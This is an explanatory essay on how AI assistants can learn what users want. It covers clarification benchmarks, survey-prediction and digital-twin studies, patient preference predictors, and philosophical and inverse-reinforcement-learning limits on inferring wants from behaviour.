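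Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether AI agents notice what they don't know while working. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured at least three facts in each. In one database task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without being told how quick a stop has to be. The agents could not find the missing facts in the instructions or files, and guessing them was not practical, but they could ask a simulated colleague.

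When given all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks and 69.1% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3% and 9.4%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3% on the database tasks and from 67.3% to 1.3% on the programming tasks. Both models could solve most of the tasks when they had the facts, so most of the drop came from not obtaining them.

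The test is severe because an agent that misses a single fact fails the task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts. If a task had four missing facts and its chance of asking for each were independent, it would find all four only 14% of the time. The simulated colleague also replied "irrelevant question" unless a question matched one of the listed gaps, whereas a real colleague would often understand what the agent meant. But models seem able to learn the skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions about one kind of task, and it also improved on the other kind.

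Newer models do better when instructed to clarify the work first. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then had to write the software without further help. For two models, they also measured performance when the agent could ask no questions and when it received the complete requirements.

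| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions to the simulated client | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 43 percentage points, and having the complete requirements raised it by another 26. Its failure rate was still 25% with the complete requirements, so those failures reflect a lack of skill, at least if the tests were fair. GPT-6 Astra scored 67%, the best of the nine models that questioned the client. There is no result for Astra with the complete requirements, so we can't tell how many of its failures were due to missing facts.

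Li and colleagues separately quizzed each agent about what the client wanted. The agents still got wrong between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that were hidden at first but that the client had since fully explained. This client was unusually good, because it had the complete requirements and a supervising model checked every reply before the agent saw it. A real client may be busy, unclear or undecided, so asking questions would probably reveal less of what they want.

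### Asking in time

An answer can also come too late, even if the work isn't finished. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a fact from an agent's instructions and supplying it at a chosen point in the work. Their model of the effect is

$$\text{VoI}(t)\le \text{VoI}(0)\,\big(1-C(t)\big)$$

where *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If an agent has spent thirty steps building a report for calendar quarters, most of that work is useless when it learns that the user meant financial quarters.

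The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts at tasks that required software tools. A missing goal means the agent lacks a fact about what the user wants produced, and a missing input means it lacks a fact about which data to use.

| When the agent received the fact | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
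| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Facts about the goal lost about three quarters of their value between the 10% and 30% points. Facts about inputs lost value more gradually at first, but one that arrived very late seems to have done more harm than good, perhaps because the agent disrupted nearly finished work to use it. The samples were small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each type of fact, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

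On their own, the models in this study did not ask questions at the best times. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, far too late to ask about the goal.

Many gaps become visible only when an assistant looks at the material, so it should not try to ask everything before it starts. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database requests but not explore the databases, the share of missing facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The best order is probably to look around first, without changing anything, and then settle the goal before doing work that depends on it. The agents in Li and colleagues' tests could do this because they were free to inspect the client's files between questions.

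### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's revised Model Spec requires a model to be faithful to what a user intends, but this doesn't always require asking her a question. The model can instead act on an assumption that it makes visible, as in the document's example about job offers. The rule for asking helps explain when this is a good idea. Suppose an assumption has probability *p* of being wrong, correcting it would take the user effort *k*, and answering a question would take effort *c*. Stating the assumption requires *pk* of effort from her on average, plus the moment it takes to read, while asking requires *c* every time. If the assistant is 90% sure and reading time is negligible, stating the assumption is better unless a correction would take more than ten times as much effort as an answer.

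The user can usually correct a draft toast in one sentence, but a correction to the rent payment would come after the overdraft fees, so the chatbot should ask before it pays. Stating an assumption also protects the user only if she notices it, which is less likely in a long report than in a two-minute toast.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly calls for reading requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If the user asks for a shorter version of her toast, deleting the second half, including the line that raises the glass, would be too literal, and replacing her childhood story with a better one would be too liberal. Both mistakes are easy to recognize in extreme cases, but the assistant may be able to shorten the toast enough only by cutting either the childhood story or the thanks to her parents. Both cuts fit her request equally well, so unless something she has said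 or written favours one, the assistant has to ask her or show her a draft.

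## How well AI predicts individual people

An assistant could skip asking a user a question if it could predict the answer. Researchers test such predictions by gathering a lot of information about people, hiding some of their survey answers, and having an AI guess the hidden answers.

### Guessing 150 answers from a life story

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each on their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American life and opinion, took a personality test, and played five games for money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the test and the games.

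In the 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different amounts of this information and tried to answer as each person would. The researchers left out 27 questions that the interviewer had essentially already asked. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's first answer to the other 150 questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
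| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and politics were hardly better than always choosing the most popular answer. Adding the interview raised accuracy by nine points, though in a check of 200 participants, the transcripts directly contained the answers to only 10.5% of the questions and implied the answers to another 31%. For example, one participant had mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, which implies having no supervisor at work.

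When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview would have done nearly as well. More information of the same kind might add little, but including the survey answers, a different kind, raised accuracy by more than three points.

The 75.2% score came from an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. With the same training but only demographic facts about each person, the model scored 62.2%, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual.

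Opus also overestimated how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. Even when it had the interview and the survey answers, the average correlation between its predicted attitudes and people's ideology was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for their real attitudes. It is therefore likely to miss opinions that don't fit the rest of someone's politics.

Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data beforehand.

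### Choices with money at stake

The interviews didn't help predict participants' choices in the games. In one game, participants decided how much money to give a stranger. In another, they decided how much to send to a partner, who would receive triple that and could return any amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and predictions from the interview and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

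People are hard to predict in these games partly because they are inconsistent. In a group of 200, participants repeated their exact choice only 53% of the time. But their choices were partly stable. Across participants, first and second choices in the same game had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with only 0.11 between Opus's predictions and the first choices.

The likely reason is that the interviews had little bearing on the games. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Opus found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Without information about a person, Opus sent half the money to the partner. With information, it sent 51% to 59% on average, while real participants sent 68%. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as how they use their computers.

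### Digital twins

Researchers often use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers on behalf of a particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people. In a first test with this dataset, twins were 71.7% accurate across 17 tasks. Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six other models on these tasks in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%.

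Such figures can overstate how much information a twin has about a person. When Zhang and Ma looked at one question at a time, the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers. Most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were within the range that random answers would produce. The twins were much better at predicting which questions a given person would give higher answers to, but this can require very little information about that person. If almost everyone rates honesty above punctuality, a twin can use that fact alone to order the two correctly for almost everyone.

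A twin can also predict a person poorly because it has too much knowledge. The tasks included 16 effects from classic experiments on judgement, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. For example, when people guess the number of African countries, their guesses tend to move towards a number they have just seen, but the twins built on one model gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a scenario about a vaccine, around 45% of people typically refuse it, but twins built on five of the models refused less than 10% of the time.

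To predict a person, a model has to set aside anything it knows that the person doesn't. Models seem to differ in how well they do this, since DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 effects and the other five models reproduced only 5 to 7.

The results are also weaker for choices like those an assistant might make for a user. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices correctly. People chose an option more often when it was offered alongside a similar but worse one, and the twins did not reproduce this. Park and colleagues report that across the twin project's 19 studies, predictions based on hundreds of a person's survey answers were barely more accurate than predictions based on demographics. Park and colleagues' own interviews probably helped more because they covered many of the same topics as the GSS.

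### Why self-agreement is not the ceiling

Researchers usually compare these predictions with test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again later. The first version of Park and colleagues' study, from 2024, became known for a figure of 85%. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* explains that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own when asked again. This figure is a ratio, not the share of answers the AI got right, and it can mislead readers into thinking that 100% is the limit.

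Suppose a user gives answer A on 80% of occasions and answer B on the other 20%, independently each time. She agrees with herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). But a predictor that always says A is right 80% of the time, which would be a ratio of 118%. In general, if she gives answer *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*,

$$P(\text{same answer twice})=\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;\max_i p_i$$

The right-hand side is the best a predictor can do if it knows her tendencies but not what will sway her on the day. Her second answer predicts her first poorly because it varies at random, as did the choices of the earlier assistant that varied its openings.

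For questions with two possible answers, one can work out roughly where the ceiling lies. If people agree with themselves a share *A* of the time, then

$$A\;\le\;\text{ceiling}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling on a model's accuracy is lowest if every answer is either certain or a coin toss, in which case it equals *A*, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. It is highest if everyone is equally likely to waver on every question. Park and colleagues' participants repeated their own answers on 88.4% of two-option questions, so the ceiling would be between 88.4% and 93.8%. The trained model scored 86.1%.

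This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent and that nobody's views have changed. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, agreement can exceed the ceiling. Someone who chose her first answer by tossing a coin and repeated it two weeks later would agree with herself perfectly, even though nobody could have predicted that first answer. Partly for this reason, Park and colleagues call their retest a generous estimate of how predictable an answer is. Changes of mind lower agreement, which is why *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats the human retest as a lower bound on reliability.

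A simulation can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. In the original analysis with the older model GPT-4o, the simulations were right 83% of the time about whether participants had a supervisor at work, while participants matched their own earlier answers about 79% of the time when asked again. This was one of the best results among many questions, so it may be partly due to luck.

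*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes that a good clone's answers should differ from a person's as much as her own would if she were asked again. By that standard Opus is too consistent, since it repeated 95% of its GSS answers in a second run, while people repeated 80% of theirs. But an assistant has no reason to copy people's inconsistency, which would only make it less accurate.

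### What a changed answer means

Suppose a user says in May that she wants a funny toast and in June that she wants a serious one. If she misread the question one of those times, an assistant could know what she wants and still mispredict that answer. If she changed her mind, perhaps after talking to her sister, the assistant needs newer evidence. If she had no preference and said whatever came to mind, there was nothing for it to know.

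Jenke and King's *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026) reports that for at least 75 years, about 25% of respondents have given a different answer when asked the same question twice, even when nothing material had changed. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, their evidence from 59 surveys shows that neither better wording nor stricter screening of respondents lowers the rate much. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) describes the two older explanations, that the opinions themselves are unstable and that surveys measure them badly. Jenke and King reject both and argue that people have stable preferences but make errors in reporting them, for example because their minds wander.

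Asking people three times can separate errors from changes of mind. Errors weaken the correlation between any two answers equally, but changes accumulate, so the first and third answers should be less alike than neighbouring ones. If *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on, the reliability of a single answer is

$$\rho=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If consecutive answers correlate at 0.6 and the first and third correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.72, and real change accounts for the rest of the instability. If all three correlations are 0.6, the reliability is also 0.6 and nobody has really changed. But the method can't distinguish an error from the lack of an opinion, because both produce random answers.

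People's inconsistency seems to account for some of the AI's mistakes. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) found in the Twin-2K-500 data that questions people answered less consistently tended to be harder for the model, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

### Whether more data would help

Earlier attempts to predict people's lives did much worse. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the competition on family outcomes that Sunstein cites, teams tried to use thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine to predict outcomes at fifteen, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best models were only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

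In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They distinguished errors that arise because a model was trained on too few families to learn the pattern from errors that remain because families with identical records have different outcomes. Data on more families can reduce only the first kind. Reducing the second requires new kinds of information about each family, some of which, such as an accident the following year, does not exist at the time of the prediction. The researchers concluded that many life outcomes will stay hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

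Park and colleagues' results show that the benefit of data on more people can shrink quickly. A conventional machine-learning model that predicted GSS answers from other survey answers scored 57.6% after training on 25 other people's answers to the question, 69.8% after 200 and 71.2% after 400. Going from 400 to 841 people raised the score only to 72.6%.

Some tastes may be hard to predict even from a detailed description of the person. In a 2017 study, Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel had students complete more than 100 measures of their traits and romantic preferences before a series of four-minute speed dates. Their models could partly predict who would be popular and who would like most of the people they met, but not who would particularly like whom. This suggests that more questionnaires of the same kind wouldn't help much, though a different kind of data, such as a recording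 of the first minute of a date, might.

### Patients who cannot answer

Predicting what a person wants matters most when nobody can ask them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to decide when key medical decisions are due. Most people have left no written instructions, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that existing instructions often don't cover the situation that arises. A relative usually decides instead. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that the relative's duty is often to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement.

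Relatives are not very good at predicting patients' wishes. A well-known 2006 systematic review found that they were right 68% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance, while *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* says this only of estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates. An accuracy of 68% is better than a coin toss, but if 68% of patients wanted the same treatment, a stranger could do as well by always naming that treatment.

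*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a personalized predictor for such cases. Developers would train a language model on a patient's writing to estimate which treatment she would choose. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if the patient's records show what she wants, doctors can read them directly and see more of the context. If the records don't show what she wants, Marchegiani argues, the model will produce plausible answers that at best reflect what similar people want.

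This seems too strict, because records can contain many weak clues without containing an answer. On GSS questions whose answers the interview neither stated nor clearly implied, Opus with the interview was still 5 points more accurate than Opus with demographics alone. However, a small advantage on survey questions is far from enough to justify withdrawing life support.

There is little direct evidence on how well AI predicts individual people. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' wishes better or worse than relatives do. A fair test would ask patients who can still answer what they want, have a relative and a model each predict their answers, and compare the accuracy of both with that of always guessing the most common answer. Even this test would not show how a patient will feel later. The same paper cites a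 review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, which would limit any predictor that relied on their earlier statements.

### From survey answers to the details of a task

Predicting a survey answer is easier in some ways than knowing the fine-grained intention behind a request. The researchers had already chosen the question and listed a few possible answers, whereas an assistant writing a toast has to work out which details matter and what the options are. The user's reaction to a particular story may also be less like a general attitude than like attraction between two people, which depends on the particular pair.

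In other ways the survey is harder. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* notes that people answer more consistently about issues that matter to them. The user cares about her sister's wedding, whereas many GSS questions concern matters that a participant rarely thinks about. An assistant may also have the user's earlier speeches and her messages to her sister, which are much closer to its task than a life story is to a question about public spending.

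The surveys also suggest that some details are not worth predicting exactly. If a toast involved ten choices, and the user was as consistent on each as Park and colleagues' participants, she would make all ten the same way two weeks later only about 10% of the time (0.795<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.10), assuming her inconsistencies were independent. She would probably be happy with many of the other versions of the toast.

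For an assistant that can ask questions, it may matter more to know which of its guesses are doubtful. Park and colleagues tested this by having Opus give a probability for every possible answer to the GSS questions for 200 participants. The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Opus with the interview and survey answers had 28% less squared error than a forecast that used the whole sample's answers for every participant, while Opus with demographics had only 3% less. Nobody has tested whether its probabilities are as reliable for the details of a toast, but if they are, it could write the parts it is sure of and ask about the rest.

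## Whether behaviour or the brain settles what someone wants

An AI could predict everything a user will do and still not know what she wants. A user who cuts the jokes from every speech may dislike jokes or be afraid of telling them badly. More evidence would often show which. Computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether such doubts could remain even if the AI knew everything a person would ever do, or every physical fact about her.

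### Inferring wants from actions

Some goals are hard to write down. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should cross a double line only when a sensible driver would. Dragan and others tried having machines learn such goals from people.

Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. It starts from a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and the task is to find the actions that earn the most reward.

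This requires an assumption about how people get from wants to actions. If a driver always picks her favourite route, taking the long road shows that she likes it. If she is bad at reading maps, it may show nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

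$$p(R)=\pi$$

Behaviour reveals at most a person's policy π (what they would do in each situation), and the AI has to work out both their reward function *R* (what they want) and their planner *p* (how they act on it). This is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the AI the best behavioural evidence possible by supposing that it already knows π, so that watching the person for longer would teach it nothing. They prove that any reward function whatever still fits, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner returns π for every reward function. Here are three accounts that fit the user who cuts jokes:

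| What she wants | How she acts on it | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches without jokes | She does what she wants most | A toast without jokes |
| Speeches with jokes | She does what she wants least | A toast with jokes |
| Nothing | She cuts jokes anyway | Any toast |

The account in the second row always fits the behaviour because two minus signs cancel. Let −*p* be the planner that applies *p* to the negative of any reward function, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

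*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, points out that when two theories in physics always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one people use. The choice matters a great deal for wants, because an assistant that acts on −*R* does the opposite of one that acts on *R*.

The assistant can't protect itself by hedging either. Suppose the right kind of toast is worth 1 to the user and the wrong kind −1, and the assistant writes a funny one with probability *q*. Compared with the best toast, it loses 2(1 − *q*) on average if she wants jokes and 2*q* if she doesn't. The larger of these is always at least 1, which is half the greatest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which shows more generally that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

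### Why the simplest account is no help

Most people would dismiss the idea that the user always does what she wants least, perhaps because it seems needlessly complicated. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity rules this idea out by comparing the accounts' Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), the length of the shortest program that generates each one.

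Any account that fits also yields the behaviour, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. The shortest description of the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest account. But anyone who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into the third account in the table by adding a few words, to the effect that she wants nothing and simply acts this way. If *p*<sub>π</sub> is the planner that always returns π, and 0 is the reward function of someone who wants nothing, then for every account (*p*, *R*) that fits,

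$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

where *c* is a small constant. The true account therefore can't be much simpler than the one on which she wants nothing. The same goes for an account on which she is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does. And the account on which she always acts against her wants is about as long as the true one, since it adds only the two minus signs.

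A few wants and fears probably take much less space to describe than a list of everything a person does, but the shortest description of her behaviour can use them too. The program that produces her behaviour may contain something very like her wants, and the third account labels the whole program "planner". We therefore can't tell from simplicity which part of the program to call her "wants".

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true account is more complicated than its rivals, because it has to specify how far each choice was a mistake. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true account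 is a single character long. In any reasonable language, though, the accounts are nearly tied in simplicity, which is enough to show that simplicity alone won't identify what someone wants.

### The assumptions people share

People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observed behaviour alone. For example, if the user reads a joke aloud, winces and deletes it, people take for granted that wincing is a sign of dislike.

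An AI can pick up the same assumptions from human writing. In a 2024 talk, Dragan recalled that about ten years earlier she had worried that a robot sent to clean a room would clear away someone's house of cards. By the time of the talk, Google's model Gemini could tell that the person probably wanted to keep it. Dragan added that such knowledge can be unstable. In one example, a model was asked about a plan to make people merely think they were happy. It rejected the plan when asked for "yes or no" and an explanation, but accepted it when asked only for "yes or no".

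The theorem still holds for human writing, because writing is also behaviour. In principle, one could read every book as written by people who always write the opposite of what they want. But an assistant doesn't need to rule this out. It can predict what the user and those who know her would say she wants, and its developers can supply the assumption that such judgements are roughly right, as the user herself assumes whenever she talks to anyone.

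The theorem therefore rules out learning what someone wants from their behaviour without any assumptions. This hardly matters when the assistant is writing a toast for the user, because it only has to predict whether she will approve. It matters more when an AI is supposed to improve on someone's own choices. To decide that the user is wrong to cut her jokes, the assistant has to separate what she wants from her mistakes, and people agree less in their assumptions about mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational. None of the user's friends will think she always acts against what she wants, but they may well disagree about whether she is afraid of telling jokes.

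### A wrong model of how people choose

Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they want more and make random mistakes, especially when the options are close. In symbols, the probability that someone chooses *A* over *B* is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{\beta G(A)}}{e^{\beta G(A)}+e^{\beta G(B)}}$$

where *G* is how much she wants each option and β is how reliably she chooses.

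Dragan (2023), in *Optimized Misalignment*, describes this model as useful but completely wrong. Real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities: cutting a joke is worth one unit more to the user than keeping it, or one unit less. If β is 1, each joke she cuts multiplies the odds that she dislikes jokes by *e*, or about 2.7, and twenty cuts multiply them by about 485 million. If she cut the jokes because she was afraid of telling them badly, the assistant is now almost certain of something false, because it treated twenty effects of the same fear as separate pieces of evidence.

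Dragan reports that even a tiny error in the wrong place in the model of the person can ruin the reward function an AI learns. She also reports that a better model of the person guarantees a better reward function if the probability of the person's behaviour is log-concave in the numbers that define the reward function. This roughly means that the evidence supports one best explanation rather than several separate ones. She thinks human behaviour probably comes close to meeting this condition but doesn't quite meet it.

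This is a more practical danger than the theorem about planners, because an assistant with a wrong but plausible model makes confident mistakes and has no reason to ask. An assistant that treats fear as a possible explanation would see that the twenty cuts are no better evidence of dislike than of fear. It could then ask her whether she would like a joke if she were sure she could tell it well.

### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

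Even an AI that knew exactly how a person chooses and had unlimited data couldn't tell some reward functions apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which ones, and they vary with the kind of data.

If people make random mistakes, their choices can reveal how much more they want one option than another. Suppose the user follows the formula above, with β equal to 1. If she chooses the childhood story over the poem 73% of the time, she wants it about one unit more. If she chooses the poem over the joke 88% of the time, she wants the poem about two units more. Someone who never made a mistake would choose the same way every time, so her choices would reveal only the order of her preferences.

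Knowing how a user ranks outcomes is not enough when the outcomes are uncertain. In the engagement story example, the user ranks the outcomes the same way whether upsetting her sister is worth −10 or −1,000. If there is a one in ten chance that the sister minds, telling the story has an expected value of 8 in the first case and −91 in the second, compared with 6 for leaving it out.

Other ambiguities make no difference. Suppose two reward functions differ only in a bonus for reaching certain stages of the work and a matching penalty for leaving them. For a step from stage *s* to stage *s*′, the difference is γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ gives each stage a number and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole plan, almost everything cancels:

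$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The remainder depends only on where the plan starts, so both reward functions rank all plans from the same starting point identically. More generally, Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for the task. They find that most kinds of data meet this condition when the task is to find the best way to act in the environment where the AI learned.

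A new environment can change that. Suppose audiences laugh at half the user's jokes, and her choices show that telling one is worth 2 to her on average. Many accounts fit, including these:

| Worth of a laugh | Worth of a silence | Average if half the jokes get a laugh | Average if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | −6 | 2 | 8.4 |
| −6 | 10 | 2 | −4.4 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data reveal only such averages, then once the odds change, the learned reward function could give an action any average value. But this ambiguity, unlike the one about planners, disappears if the AI watches the person in enough different environments. If the user's choices in front of the livelier audience show that a joke is worth 3.6 to her there, only the first row fits. Common sense had already made the third row very unlikely. An assistant that has learned her tastes from work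 presentations should still be careful about applying them to a wedding.

### Looking inside

When someone's behaviour fits several accounts of what they want, the mental process behind it may show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Anyone who could follow the reasoning in her head would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she was trying to win or lose.

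They add that this works only if the reader knows what each part of the procedure stands for. A variable in a computer program might be named "Bob's behaviour", although the name could be misleading, but a brain contains no such labels.

The argument from physics assumed that some rule leads from physical facts to wants. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis tried to describe one. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the history of each particle in his body, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's version, in which the interpreter can use only behaviour as evidence.

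Lewis answered that the correct interpretation is the one that best fits common-sense principles about people. The principle of charity is to interpret Karl as believing and wanting roughly what we would in his place, after a life like his. The rationalization principle is to give him beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does. Four further principles connect his beliefs and desires with his language. These principles serve much the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, but Lewis thought that they help to define the words "belief" and "desire", so that someone who says Karl always does what he wants least is no longer using "want" to mean want.

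The principles may still not settle what someone wants. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine the theory of choice that Lewis used to make rationalization precise. In that theory, choices depend on how likely an outcome seems multiplied by how much it matters. For example, the user may cut a joke because she thinks it has an 80% chance of failing and would mind that a little (0.8 × 5 = 4), or because she thinks it has a 10% chance of failing and would mind that very much (0.1 × 40 = 4). The product is the same, so her choice doesn't show which explanation is right. Other theories separate likelihood from importance, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each of them either requires more consistency than real people have or relies on information that physical facts alone would not provide.

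In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on such theorems. Lewis required people to be only roughly rational, and in his later theory he also considered how they would respond to new evidence. If the user put the joke back after hearing a test audience laugh at it, that would suggest she had expected it to fail. Lewis also limited what people can intelligibly want, ruling out, for example, a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Elliott acknowledges that Lewis only sketched these limits, so it is hard to say how much they settle.

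### Other people with the same kind of brain

Lewis later wrote that interpreting Karl alone was a mistake. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), he compares people to mass-produced calculators. In every calculator of one model, a certain electrical state means that a particular number is in register 17. If a defect causes that state to have an odd effect in one calculator, the state still means the same thing there, because of what it does in the others.

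The same reasoning might help with the jokes. Suppose a certain brain state leads most people to seek out jokes, and the user is in that state whenever she cuts one. Then she probably wants the joke, even though her behaviour doesn't show it, and something else, such as fear, stops her from keeping it.

But this reply has limits. Lewis allowed that human brains may differ so much that nobody else's is a useful guide to Karl's. Comparing the user with other people can show that she isn't an exception, but we still need something like the principle of charity to rule out the idea that everyone always does what they want least.

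No one has yet turned these ideas into a working rule. Chalmers says philosophers are far from a complete theory of which physical conditions amount to wanting something, although partial theories seem possible. So even an AI with a perfect brain scan would have to rely partly on ordinary judgement.

### Questions that may have no answer

Lewis held that two physically identical people can't differ in what they want. On his view, if all the physical facts together leave a question about Karl's wants open, the question has no determinate answer. Lewis wrote that "where determination by P leaves off, there indeterminacy begins", with *P* standing for the physical facts. There would then be nothing for an AI to know, as with the two last lines for the toast.

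W. V. Quine, whose work Davidson and Lewis built on, thought that such questions are common. In his best-known example, from 1960, a linguist hears speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two are always present together. Quine argued that either translation would fit everything the speakers ever say, given suitable changes to the translation of other words, and that no further fact makes one of them right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the general conclusion as the claim that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

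Lewis accepted this for the meanings of individual words. He also accepted that some people's desires are too confused to have one best interpretation, and suggested a compulsive thief as an example. But he refused to believe that two conflicting accounts of someone's desires could both fit every principle perfectly. He wrote that a proof that they could would only show that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument.

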